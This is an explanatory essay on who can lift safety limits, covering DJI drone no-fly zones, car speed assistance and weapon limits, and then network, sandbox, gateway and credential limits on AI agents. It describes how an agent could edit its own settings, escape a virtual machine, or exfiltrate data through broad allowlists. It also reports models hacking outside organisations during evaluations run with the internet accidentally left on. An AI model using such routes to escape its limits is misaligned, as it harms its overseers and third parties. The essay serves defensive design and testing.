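A limit that withstands tampering also stops people who have a good reason to exceed it. A fire crew may need to fly a drone beside a runway, and a technician may need to run a machine outside its normal range to find a fault. The designer has to decide before selling the system who can lift the limit, for how long and on what evidence.

| Who can lift it | How to request it | How long it lasts | What to log | If the approving party is slow, closed or hostile |
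|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | There is no procedure | Not applicable | Attempts to exceed the limit | Nobody can block a request, but nobody can correct a mistake either |
| The manufacturer | An application with proof of permission | The dates and area of the job | The application, the decision and who made it | The operator waits, or is stuck if the company closes |
| A regulator | A flight application, which the device can check automatically | As long as the permission | The permission and the flight | The operator waits, and an official can refuse for bad reasons |
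| The operator, with a recorded reason | A statement of the reason on the device | One flight or one shift | Who, when, where and why | The operator can go ahead, and any dispute comes later |
| The operator, freely | A switch or setting | Until someone switches the limit back on | Possibly nothing | Nobody else is involved |

If a limit has no legitimate exceptions, nobody should be able to lift it. For example, a radiotherapy machine never needs to fire its strong beam at a patient without the X-ray equipment in place. But a no-fly zone has many legitimate exceptions, so somebody has to be able to lift it.

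The party that approves lifting a limit can also be hostile to the user. In January 2026 the FAA declared no-fly zones around Department of Homeland Security facilities and vehicles. The zones affect people who use drones to film arrests (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *FAA announces no-fly zone around DHS operations*, 2026). These people currently risk prosecution and the loss of their drones. If drones enforced the FAA's zones automatically, theirs couldn't take off, and a court ruling in their favour would come too late for them to film the arrest.

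Recording a reason works much like emergency access in hospital computer systems, where a doctor can open a restricted record at once but has to justify it afterwards. It also takes less staff time than reviewing every request in advance. If operators make 10,000 requests a week and each takes 5 minutes to review, reviewing them all in advance takes 833 hours, the work of about 21 full-time employees, while checking 2 per cent of them afterwards takes 17 hours. The log has to be stored where the operator can't edit it, and someone has to read it.

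### DJI's zones and unlocking procedure

DJI put no-fly zones into its drones in 2013. It added one over Washington in January 2015, after a government employee crashed a drone on the White House grounds. Bruce Schneier's *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015) explained that the motors wouldn't start within a 15-mile zone. DJI called the update mandatory, but Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015) reported that most owners could decline it and lose only later features.

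In November 2015 DJI announced a "self-authorize" function that let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some zones where its drones otherwise wouldn't fly (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). Verification required a phone number and a credit card, which helped identify the pilot but didn't show that the pilot had permission to fly in the zone.

DJI's system eventually had four types of zone: restricted, authorization, enhanced warning and warning (DroneDeploy, *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*). Operators could unlock authorization zones themselves, but they had to apply to DJI for a licence to unlock a restricted zone. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Verge that an employee looked at every application and that the company tried to answer within an hour, around the clock (Hollister, *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*).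 DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) says that authorised operators waited hours or days. Neither article gives figures, and both could be right if DJI processed simple applications quickly and unusual ones slowly.

Police and fire services could join a programme for "qualified entities" that was meant to speed things up. Wayne Baker, who is responsible for public safety at DJI, told Hollister that pilots still had trouble when they changed logins or went to help in another area. That is a serious weakness, because crews work outside their usual area during large disasters.

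DJI then replaced the locks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It began in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and scheduled the last EU countries for January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI extended it to its remaining international markets from 17 November 2025 and planned to close the unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). A drone that misses the update could keep its old zones after the service closes, when its owner can no longer request a licence. A manufacturer that closes such a service should first make sure its locks can still be opened.

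### DJI's reasons

DJI argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible, and that in more than ten years regulators had chosen not to require geofencing. It also complained that pilots needed approval twice. A pilot could get the FAA's permission immediately through LAANC, an automated system for flights in controlled airspace, and then have to wait for DJI to review the same flight by hand. Welsh estimated that about half of urban America lies inside controlled airspace. A roof surveyor with an FAA time slot could lose the job because DJI's licence came too late. DJI's airport zones also followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's map.

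These are faults, but DJI could have corrected the last two without removing the locks. It could have loaded the FAA's map, as it did, and let a LAANC approval unlock the drone. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that an earlier Embry-Riddle study recommended combining manufacturers' geofences with the FAA's approval systems, and that DJI was already planning upgrades in that direction. The same study found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it strictly restricted them, which is a reason to doubt that warnings will deter many.

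DJI also maintains that its system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with the system's ability to keep motors from starting. Welsh denied that saving money was the focus, although he said the burden on the company's staff had been "growing exponentially". Baker conceded that the improvement was not in aviation safety.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected in public posts quoted by Engadget. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety" when it was based on risk, but the quoted posts don't include that evidence. He expected the greatest effect on pilots who know least about airspace restrictions. His former job gives him unusual knowledge of the system and some reason to defend it.

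### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a DJI Mini 3 Pro and a firefighting aircraft collided over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. DJI made the American change four days later, so the change can't have caused the collision, though the two are often mentioned together. By DJI's account, the collision didn't prompt the decision either, because the company had planned the change months earlier.

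The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) reports that Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at fire damage. The FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting aircraft and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing, and repairs cost at least $65,169. All firefighting flights stopped for 30 minutes, according to NBC 7 San Diego, and the damaged aircraft was out of action for several days. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) reports that Akemann was sentenced to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention.

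Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofence and that the geofence had failed. Welsh told Hollister that DJI had covered the fires with a zone that pilots could unlock themselves. He also said that a drone receives a temporary restriction only if its operator connects to the internet. Akemann's drone may therefore not have received the zone, or he may have unlocked it. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

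In either case, the collision is evidence about the old system, under which a temporary lock might not reach the drone and its pilot could lift it. Welsh defended letting pilots lift the lock, arguing that a hard lock might hamper firefighters' own drones without stopping sightseers who hadn't downloaded it. He was right about downloads, but firefighters could have received keys in advance, and a hard lock would still have stopped any sightseer whose drone had the zone loaded.

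### Incursions since the change

The FAA's counts of drone sightings near airports show no lasting rise. The Debrief reports 327 sightings in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025, a 26 per cent increase that is consistent with the removal of the locks that January. But *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports only 320 in the first quarter of 2026. The near-doubling in its title, to 601 in the second quarter, is mostly seasonal, since sightings also rose from 411 to 617 between the same quarters of 2025.

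The figures are too crude to show that the change did no harm. They are counts of reports, some of them mistaken, and don't separate DJI's drones from others. The update also reached drones gradually, as pilots installed it.

A growing share of crop-dusting operators report unsafe encounters with drones, but the increase began before the change. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of operators had at least one such encounter in 2023, 16 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. Most farmland was probably outside DJI's no-fly zones anyway.

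A better test would compare DJI flights inside the former zones before and after January 2025. The Embry-Riddle team, whose ASSURE report lists the withdrawal as a safety concern, stopped recording flights two months before the withdrawal. Recording again at the same sites would provide much of the data for the comparison.

One court case shows a harm that would not appear in the counts. In September 2025 Devin Montgomery flew a drone in a restricted zone around a federal building in Portland, Oregon. His lawyer wrote to the judge that he had believed his Chinese-made drone "would not operate" in such an area (Haub (2025), in *United States v. Devin P. Montgomery*). The letter doesn't name the maker, and a defence lawyer has good reason to offer an innocent explanation. But the mistake is easy to make after a decade of drones that would not fly in restricted zones. A manufacturer that removes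 a limit should clearly tell existing owners that it is gone, as well as describing the new warnings.

### Speed assistance in cars

The EU also leaves car drivers in control, but it doesn't let the manufacturer withdraw the limit. Since July 2024 all new cars sold there have needed intelligent speed assistance, which takes the speed limit from road signs or a digital map. Depending on the car, it alerts the driver with a sound or vibration, pushes back against the accelerator pedal or reduces the speed. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, drivers must always be able to go faster than the system suggests and to switch it off, but it must be on again the next time the car starts.

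This arrangement suits a system that sometimes misreads signs. If a car on a motorway applied the 30 km/h limit from a sign on a side road and the driver couldn't override it, the car could slow down in fast traffic and cause an accident. The system switches back on automatically for the next journey, which helps drivers who forget to turn it on again but does little to stop those who switch it off every time they drive.

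### Time and area limits on autonomous weapons

The US military sets the limits on its own autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires these weapons to be designed to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or seek further input from the operator before continuing.

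The commander can therefore choose a larger area or a longer period without approval from the manufacturer or an outside regulator, but the weapon can't extend either by itself. An army would be unlikely to accept a need for such approval after seeing what a supplier's speed cap did to Ukraine's drones. The drawback is that the organisation with the strongest reason to relax the limit also controls it. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all but the legal part of that review when there is an urgent military need. People outside the department may never learn how often this happens.

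### Arguments for operator control

DJI's main argument is that the pilot should decide whether to enter a closed zone, because the law holds the pilot responsible for doing so. Welsh compares a drone to a Cessna, which doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere. But a Cessna pilot has had many hours of training, while Welsh himself says that a customer could buy one of DJI's early drones and be flying within 30 minutes. Punishment is also rare. The FAA took action against the licences of eight drone pilots in 2025, a year with about 1,860 reported drone sightings near airports. Many of those reports were probably unfounded, and the FAA can also impose fines, but a careless pilot is unlikely to expect either penalty.

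Emergencies provide a stronger argument. A drone with a heat-sensing camera can find a lost child in bad weather, and an hour's wait for a licence could matter a great deal. DJI told Hollister that it knew of no death or serious damage caused by a late unlock, but thought it reasonable to infer the risk. Critics can rightly reply that emergency services need their own keys and sightseers don't, but Baker's experience with crews in unfamiliar areas shows that no list of approved users will be complete. That experience is a better argument for an immediate unlock with a recorded reason than for having no lock.

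Owning a drone doesn't include the right to fly it over a runway, just as owning a lorry doesn't include the right to remove its speed governor. Some owners still object to any lock because they paid for the drone. Their objection is stronger when a company adds a restriction after the sale that no law requires and the buyer hasn't agreed to. Schneier compared DJI's zones to digital rights management, the software that restricts what buyers can do with films and music, and expected them to fail in the same ways.

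Someone who replaces a drone's satellite receiver or motor has to test it, perhaps in a workshop near an airport. If only the manufacturer can lift the lock that stops the drone flying there, the manufacturer controls who can do repairs. But a repair mode is an obvious way around the limit, as Nvidia found when its developers' driver restored full mining speed. A drone could allow motor tests at power too low to lift it off the ground, which would cover many repairs without allowing flight in the restricted zone.

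### Arguments against operator control

The people most at risk from a bad decision are often not the ones making it. The two crew members in the firefighting aircraft had no say in Akemann's flight. A lock can also cause injuries. In May 2021 a pilot demonstrated a DJI Matrice in the car park of a county jail in Georgia, next to a restricted zone he didn't know about. The drone hovered about seven feet up and did not land when commanded. When he tried to pull out its batteries, a propeller damaged tendons and nerves in his hand (Niles, in *NTSB Investigating Drone Pilot Injury*). He had missed the warnings and should have kept his hands away, but a drone should always be able to land when it is safe. The control for getting out of a dangerous position should therefore be separate from the control for lifting a limit.

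Haste is another reason not to leave the decision entirely to the operator, who may have a client waiting and can dismiss a warning in a second. Prosecutors allege that Allan Nip flew a drone near the finish line of the 2024 Boston Marathon despite a warning on his controller that the zone was restricted (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Boston Man Charged with Violating National Defense Airspace*). In Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates*, an employee of a company that sells protection against such flights recalls that DJI's lock once delayed a pilot long enough for police to reach him before take-off. The same lock would have delayed a rescue team as well. Asking for a typed reason slows a careless pilot a little and delays a rescue team by only a few seconds.

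Preventing deliberate misuse is the weakest of the three arguments for a lock on a drone. Welsh points out that somebody could defeat the lock by wrapping the satellite receiver in tin foil. A manufacturer could prevent the drone from flying without a satellite signal, but that would also ground it indoors and under bridges, and a determined pilot could buy another make. The lock mainly protects against carelessness, and Akemann and Montgomery both seem to have been careless rather than malicious.

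A consumer drone should probably have a lock that the operator can lift in most zones by giving a name and a reason, and that returns after landing. Near runways and over active fires, the drone should require the aviation authority's approval and check for it automatically. Emergency crews need keys that work anywhere in the country and without an internet connection. An unlock shouldn't expire in mid-air, because a drone that suddenly stops responding to commands over a runway is more dangerous than one that stays five minutes too long. The log of unlocks should go to an independent body that deletes it after a fixed period, since a permanent list of who flew where would be useful to a hostile official.

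## Limiting the computers and networks an AI agent can use

Unlike a drone, an AI agent can sometimes remove its own limits, because its ordinary work is editing files and running programs, and the settings that limit it may be in a file it can edit.

The model behind an agent only produces text, and it usually runs in its developer's data centre. A separate program, often on the user's computer, reads the text, carries out any commands in it and sends the results back. The agent's environment is the machine those commands run on, plus the files and network they can access. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault in its checkout page. The agent needs the page's code, a way to run tests, and perhaps two software libraries from the internet. It doesn't need the payroll files or the rest of the internet, although an employee's laptop may have access to both.

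Two parties often operate an agent: the user who gives it tasks, and the company that deploys it and manages the machines. The developer makes the model and usually the program around it. Anthropic, for example, makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The table starts at the model and moves outwards.

| Where the limit sits | Agent | User | Deploying company | Developer |
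|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Can disregard it | Can rewrite it or add to it | Can rewrite it | Can change how well models follow instructions |
| Check in the agent's program | Can change it if the settings are within reach | Usually can | Can lock some settings | Can change it with an update |
| Isolation by the operating system | Can change it if the settings are within reach | Usually can | Can require it | Can change the defaults with an update |
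| Virtual machine | Needs a flaw or an opening somebody left | Can, on the user's own computer | Can, if it runs the host machine | Can, if it hosts the machine |
| Network gateway | Needs a flaw or an administrator's password | Can't, unless the user runs the gateway | Can | Can't, unless it runs the gateway |
| Missing physical connection | Can't | Needs physical access | Can | Can't |

### Instructions and permission checks

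The easiest limit to add is an instruction in the prompt, the text that sets the agent's task. "Do not use the internet" is a rule, like the law on drone heights, and nothing enforces it if the model misreads it or makes an exception. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns of another weakness, prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in a web page or bug report and the agent follows them.

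An instruction not to use the internet is still worth giving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and it misleads the model if it is false.

A company can test whether an agent follows an instruction by giving it tasks that it can't complete without breaking the instruction, and counting the breaches. As with test flights of a geofence, a few hundred runs without a breach can't show that breaches are very rare, and the result applies only to tasks like those in the test.

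The agent's program can also check each command before running it, and refuse it or ask the user. Anthropic explains that Claude Code bases these decisions on the text of the command and, in one mode, on a second model's judgement of whether the command is safe. But a command can do more than its text suggests. For example, a rule against a program that downloads web pages doesn't necessarily stop an approved test script from opening its own connection. The tester should therefore try the forbidden action directly and then from inside a script.

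Users can normally add rules that approve whole groups of commands, or turn off approval requests altogether. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes what Codex can do and when it must ask as separate settings, so turning off the requests leaves the technical boundary in place. A single option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the boundary and the requests.

### Isolation by the operating system

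A sandbox is a restricted area in which the operating system itself blocks access to other files and networks. The block also applies to any further programs that a command starts, so the test script in the last example would fail to connect. The two companies' products have rather different defaults:

| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex on the user's computer (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until somebody turns it on | On |
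| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on, only to approved addresses | Off |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Windows without its Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |
| What the company can lock | The sandbox itself, the list of approved addresses and some other settings | Which sandbox modes staff can choose, and the network policy |

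Claude Code's sandbox limits only the commands the agent runs. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow the program's permission rules. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords, so the shop's payroll files are readable unless somebody blocks them.

The sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing, because Claude Code by default runs commands without one if a required component isn't installed. A company can make the program refuse to start instead, which is safer. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but if a standing rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

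Claude Code and Codex both protect their own settings from the agent. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to its settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. Codex makes its settings folder read-only. In Claude Code, this protection is part of the file limits, so a user who turns those limits off may also let the agent's next command widen its access.

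The code that an agent works on often comes from somebody else, in a folder called a repository, which can include Claude Code settings that loosen the sandbox. Claude Code ignores those settings if the company's administrators require the sandbox and forbid retries outside it. But employees can still exempt commands from the sandbox or open more folders to it in their personal settings, because most of those options have no company-wide lock.

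OpenAI's administrators can set requirements for Codex that users can't override. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the read-only mode and the mode that can write to the working folder, not the full-access mode (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer arrangement in which administrators list the permitted profiles and Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions.

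Testing a sandbox requires running a command the way the agent would. In Claude Code, a command that the user types usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the agent's limits. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which the sandbox should block. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and disk. A container is a lighter version that shares the host computer's operating system. Either can hold only the files that the task needs, which removes the need for rules against reading other files, such as payroll records. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines such as these, with a separate one for each user or job that must not share data.

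The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. Setup scripts with full internet access first install whatever the task requires. Then the agent starts, by default with no internet access. The scripts would therefore install the shop's two libraries before the agent could send anything out. The user can turn on internet access for the agent, and the scripts would still install a poisoned library during setup.

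An agent can leave a virtual machine through a flaw in the software that imitates the computer, or through an opening that somebody made for convenience, such as a folder shared with the host. The tester should look for shared folders and devices from inside the virtual machine and try to connect to the host. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to have the model itself search for a way out before the real tests begin. During this search, a person supervises closely, the machine has no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first. If the model finds no way out, that is useful evidence that the sandbox can contain this model, but weaker evidence that it can contain the next one.

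### Network gateways and allowlists

A gateway controls the data that passes between two networks. If all of an agent's traffic must pass through a gateway on a separate machine, the agent can't edit the gateway's rules even if it gains full control of its own machine. Claude Code and Codex include similar filters that run on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox. These filters are easier to set up, but the user controls them.

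The gateway's allowlist names the addresses the agent may contact, and it is only as strict as its broadest entry. Codex's cloud version includes a ready-made list of 71 domains for common programming needs, among them github.com, google.com and azure.com. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, so an agent that can reach github.com could upload the shop's code to a stranger's account. Anthropic warns of the same risk, and adds that its built-in filter relies on the name the connecting program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so the filter can't verify where the connection ends.

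Codex users can also restrict the agent to requests that normally only read pages. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests. A better solution for the shop is to keep copies of approved libraries on its own server and make that server the only library source on the list.

The settings that control these limits vary by product. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has a firewall that is on by default, but users can add allowed addresses or turn it off in each repository's settings (GitHub, 2025). On a user's own computer, Codex has separate settings for network access and the network filter, and turning on only network access lets commands reach any address. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and in that mode sandboxed commands can also reach addresses that aren't on the allowlist, unless someone has made the allowlist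 strict.

Some connections don't pass through the customer's gateway. OpenAI explains that certain outside tools connect from OpenAI's service rather than the customer's machine, so the customer has to limit those tools separately.

The tester should try four connections from inside the environment: an allowed address, a forbidden one, a forbidden one given as a number instead of a name, and a connection that isn't web traffic. If the allowed address fails too, the network may be down. The gateway's log should show every attempt that reached it.

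### Firewall rules and one-way links

An allowlist still permits traffic in both directions. A firewall can enforce a stricter rule, such as letting data go from network A to network B but not back. That rule is a line in a settings file. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* calls the firewall's software-based rule set its greatest strength and weakness. Within a minute, the rule can be corrected by an administrator or reversed by an intruder who has the administrator's password.

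A data diode enforces the same rule with hardware. In the common optical version, which LMU (2026) describes in lecture notes, a single optical fibre runs from a light transmitter in a device on network A to a receiver in a device on network B. A stolen password or faulty update can't send data back because there is no transmitter on B's side and no return fibre. Someone would have to install new parts on site to reverse the link.

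The missing return path also makes ordinary work harder. In a normal file transfer, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends what hasn't. Across a diode, the sender gets no confirmation, so it has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair gaps. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry therefore describes hardware that can't send anything back, combined with software that copies databases and imitates servers. A mistake in that software can cause files to be lost but can't open a return path.

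The direction of a one-way link depends on the harm to prevent. An inward link lets an agent receive documents but not leak them or attack anything outside, and a person has to collect its results. An outward link can carry the agent's logs to a recorder where the agent can't alter them, but it doesn't stop leaks. MITRE's *Directional Network Link* describes a similar use of outward links in industry, where staff can view data from a safety system without being able to interfere with it.

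New Zealand's GCSB, a government security agency, points out that diodes require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it harder for an attacker to break in and extract information by the same path. However, an agent with both an inward and an outward diode can still exchange messages slowly with the outside world, unless somebody checks what leaves.

Using a one-way data diode or physically disconnecting the network works only if the agent's model runs on a machine inside the boundary. If the model runs in the developer's data centre, the agent needs a two-way connection to it, so the strictest practical limit is an allowlist containing the model's address and little else. Anthropic asks its evaluators to use this arrangement.

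One-way hardware needs checking as well. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) warns that if the sending and receiving circuits share a board, the board's wiring could create a hidden return channel. Waterfall sells a competing product, but the concern is reasonable and a buyer can ask about it. A certification document on sec-certs for one optical diode, OPSWAT's NetWall OD-101, describes separate sending and receiving devices, each modified to work in only one direction. The buyer should still send test data both ways, and an inspector should then look for any other connection between the two networks, since a forgotten cable or a wireless card would let data bypass the diode. The same inspection is the main test for a machine that should have no connection at all.

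### Limiting how much data can leave

Where a two-way connection has to stay open, a company can limit its capacity. A line of 1 megabit per second carries 1,000,000 bits, or 125,000 bytes, each second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most it can carry is:

125,000 × 86,400 = 10.8 billion bytes, or 10.8 GB a day

At 10.8 GB a day, transferring one terabyte (1,000 GB) takes about 93 days. A 1-gigabit-per-second office line could carry it in 2 hours and 13 minutes.

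| What leaves | Size | Shortest time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| A file of passwords | 1 KB | 8 milliseconds |
| The shop's code | 100 MB | 13 minutes |
| A customer database | 5 GB | 11 hours |
| An AI model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 TB | 93 days |

The limit therefore helps protect very large files but is almost useless for small ones. It doesn't stop harmful commands either, since a command to delete a database takes only a few dozen bytes. Compression can shorten the transfer times, particularly for text. The 93 days help only if somebody is watching the traffic. If staff check it once a day, a thief can take at most about 1 per cent of the terabyte before the next check.

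Even an agent that writes 1,000 characters a second uses less than 1 per cent of the line's capacity. But a 2 GB software download would take nearly four and a half hours, so the company should either limit only outgoing data or install the software beforehand.

A speed setting in a router is a software limit that an administrator can raise. A serial port whose circuits can't exceed 115,200 bits per second is a hardware limit. It sends ten bits for each byte, so it carries about 1 GB a day and would need almost three years to send the terabyte. The company can test either limit by sending out a file and timing it. At 1 Mbit/s, 1 GB should take at least 2 hours and 13 minutes.

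### Evaluations with the internet left on

These limits can all be missing even when everyone believes they are in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of Claude's hacking skills in fictional networks built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company.

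Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incident it found dated from April. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Greg Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed them either.

The first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. In a later follow-up, Anthropic reported that the search had missed a set of runs that also had access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and found no other incidents of similar severity. A company searching for missing limits shouldn't start from its own list of where they might be missing.

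Reading transcripts was also a poor way to find the fault. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. The first three incidents it found involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of those six. Testing the connection would probably have revealed the fault before the first run, even if Claude never used the opening.

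Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompt did not provide a second layer, because its writers had relied on the same false belief about the internet connection. Anthropic now wants someone to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and has added a monitor that stops a run if the model unexpectedly gets internet access.

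A company that relies on an agent having no internet access can build the check into the start of each run:

1. Set up a server outside the boundary that the company controls and can watch.
2. From inside the environment, with the same account and program as the agent, try to reach that server in several ways.
3. Contact an address that should work, to show that the test itself is working.
4. Refuse to start the agent if the outside server receives anything or the permitted address doesn't answer.
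5. Repeat the test during long runs, because somebody may change the configuration after the start.

This is like the self-test that an American drone must pass before take-off. The test takes seconds, and because the refusal is automatic, nobody has to remember to read the result. If a partner hosts the machines, the company relying on the limit should run the test itself. Remote attestation could show which software the partner's machine had loaded, but not whether somebody had left the network around it open.

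## Limiting the tools and accounts an AI agent can use

A network limit can let an agent reach a hotel-booking site, but it doesn't control what the agent buys there. That depends on the agent's tools and accounts. A tool is a function that the agent's program offers to the model, such as "search flights" or "book a room". Most tools send requests to a service on somebody else's computers, which carries them out if the account has permission.

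Suppose a company wants no single booking to cost more than €500. It can add a check to the booking tool, so that the tool refuses a more expensive room before contacting the booking service. Or it can have the service refuse bookings over €500 from the company's account. In ordinary use, both methods have the same result.

An update might drop the tool's check, an employee might install another tool for the same site, or an agent that can run programs might find the account's key in a settings file and contact the service directly. In all three cases the tool's check no longer applies, but the service still rejects a booking for a €501 room. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same weakness in plugins, the software that connects AI systems to services. Anyone can write a plugin that leaves out a requirement, so the paper suggests restricting the service itself.

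A tester can find out where a limit is enforced by sending the service a forbidden request with the agent's credentials but without using the agent's software. If the request succeeds, only the software was enforcing the limit. A check there is still useful because it catches mistakes early and can give the model a clear reason for the refusal.

### Four limits on a travel-booking agent

Suppose a company in Lisbon uses an agent to book business trips. The agent may use only two named booking sites, spend no more than €500 per trip and book only within the European Union. It must also tell the sites that it is an AI agent.

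| Limit | Where to enforce it | Who could remove it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named sites | A network gateway outside the agent's machine | The gateway's administrator | From the agent's machine, try both sites and then a third |
| €500 in total | The card issuer, on a card used only for this trip | The issuer, or whoever manages the company's cards | Pay €300, then try to pay €201 |
| Bookings in the EU | The booking service's rules for the company's account | The service, or the company's travel manager | Without the agent's software, try to book a refundable room in Zurich |
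| Disclosure | The software that sends the agent's requests, backed by a site that refuses undisclosed ones from this account | Whoever runs the software, unless the site keeps its rule | Send the site a booking request without the disclosure |

The gateway doesn't cover an agent that browses from its provider's computers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does this. The Lisbon company would have to run an agent on its own machines or rely on whatever settings the provider offers.

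A cap on each payment does not limit an agent's total spending. With a cap of €500 per payment, an agent that makes 20 payments can spend up to €10,000. A total cap of €500, enforced by the card issuer, limits the agent to that amount however many payments it makes. A cap of €500 a day would allow up to €15,000 in a 30-day month.

If an AI agent has a €500 budget to spend across two sites, the card issuer is the best place to enforce it because the issuer processes the payments to both. Each site can count only its own sales, so a €500 cap at each would let the agent spend €1,000. The issuer also has to count pending payments, or two €300 payments sent at the same moment might both go through.

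The agent can still get around the issuer's cap if an employee has saved another card in the booking account. It can also reserve a room that the company pays for on arrival, which creates a debt without using the card. The company should remove any other saved cards and restrict the account to prepaid rates. The cap then limits the company's loss, but the agent can still spend €480 on a room for the wrong week.

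### Credentials, approval and revocation

An agent with an employee's password can usually do everything the employee can do on a site, such as cancel trips or change the payment card. The service can instead issue the agent a token, a string of data that represents a limited permission. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists OAuth, a standard for issuing such tokens, among the existing standards that could apply to agents.

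*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) recommends tying an agent's permission to a particular client and set of operations, with an expiry time and a limit on reuse. The service should enforce all of these limits. An agent that books travel may need several days to search but only a minute to book, so it could hold a search token for a week. It would receive a booking token only after a person approved the trip, and that token would be valid for one booking within ten minutes. A thief who copied the search token could learn the company's travel plans but couldn't buy anything.

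Narrow permissions are harder to choose when nobody can predict what the agent will need, and Booth and colleagues pose how to choose them as an open question. For example, if an airline cancels a flight at midnight, an agent that isn't allowed to cancel the hotel booking has to wake someone for approval. The company using the agent could let it make free cancellations and require approval for the rest.

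Agents differ in when they ask for approval. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, four were browser agents that asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. ChatGPT Agent asks before checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser continues without asking once it has started. These prompts are part of the agent's software, so an update can remove them. The update would not remove a confirmation request that the bank or booking service sends to an employee's phone.

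The person approving a booking should see the hotel, dates, total price and cancellation terms from the service's own records. The agent's summary is less reliable, because prompt injection may have misled the agent. The approval should cover only that booking at that price. If the price rises from €480 to €620 before payment, the service should require a new approval.

Someone must also be able to withdraw an agent's permissions. Staufer and colleagues report that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four autonomous agents had none. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Stopping an agent doesn't disable a token that somebody has copied, so the company should also freeze the card and revoke the tokens, then review the bookings already made. The company can test revocation beforehand by revoking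 a spare token and timing how long the service keeps accepting it.

Revoking a malfunctioning agent's token at one service doesn't stop it from using others. This is one reason Chan and colleagues propose an identifier that several services can recognise.

### What an agent's identifier should state

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID. An instance is roughly one user's session. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID consists of a unique string and a set of attributes. The attributes they tentatively suggest are documentation of the system, a record of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

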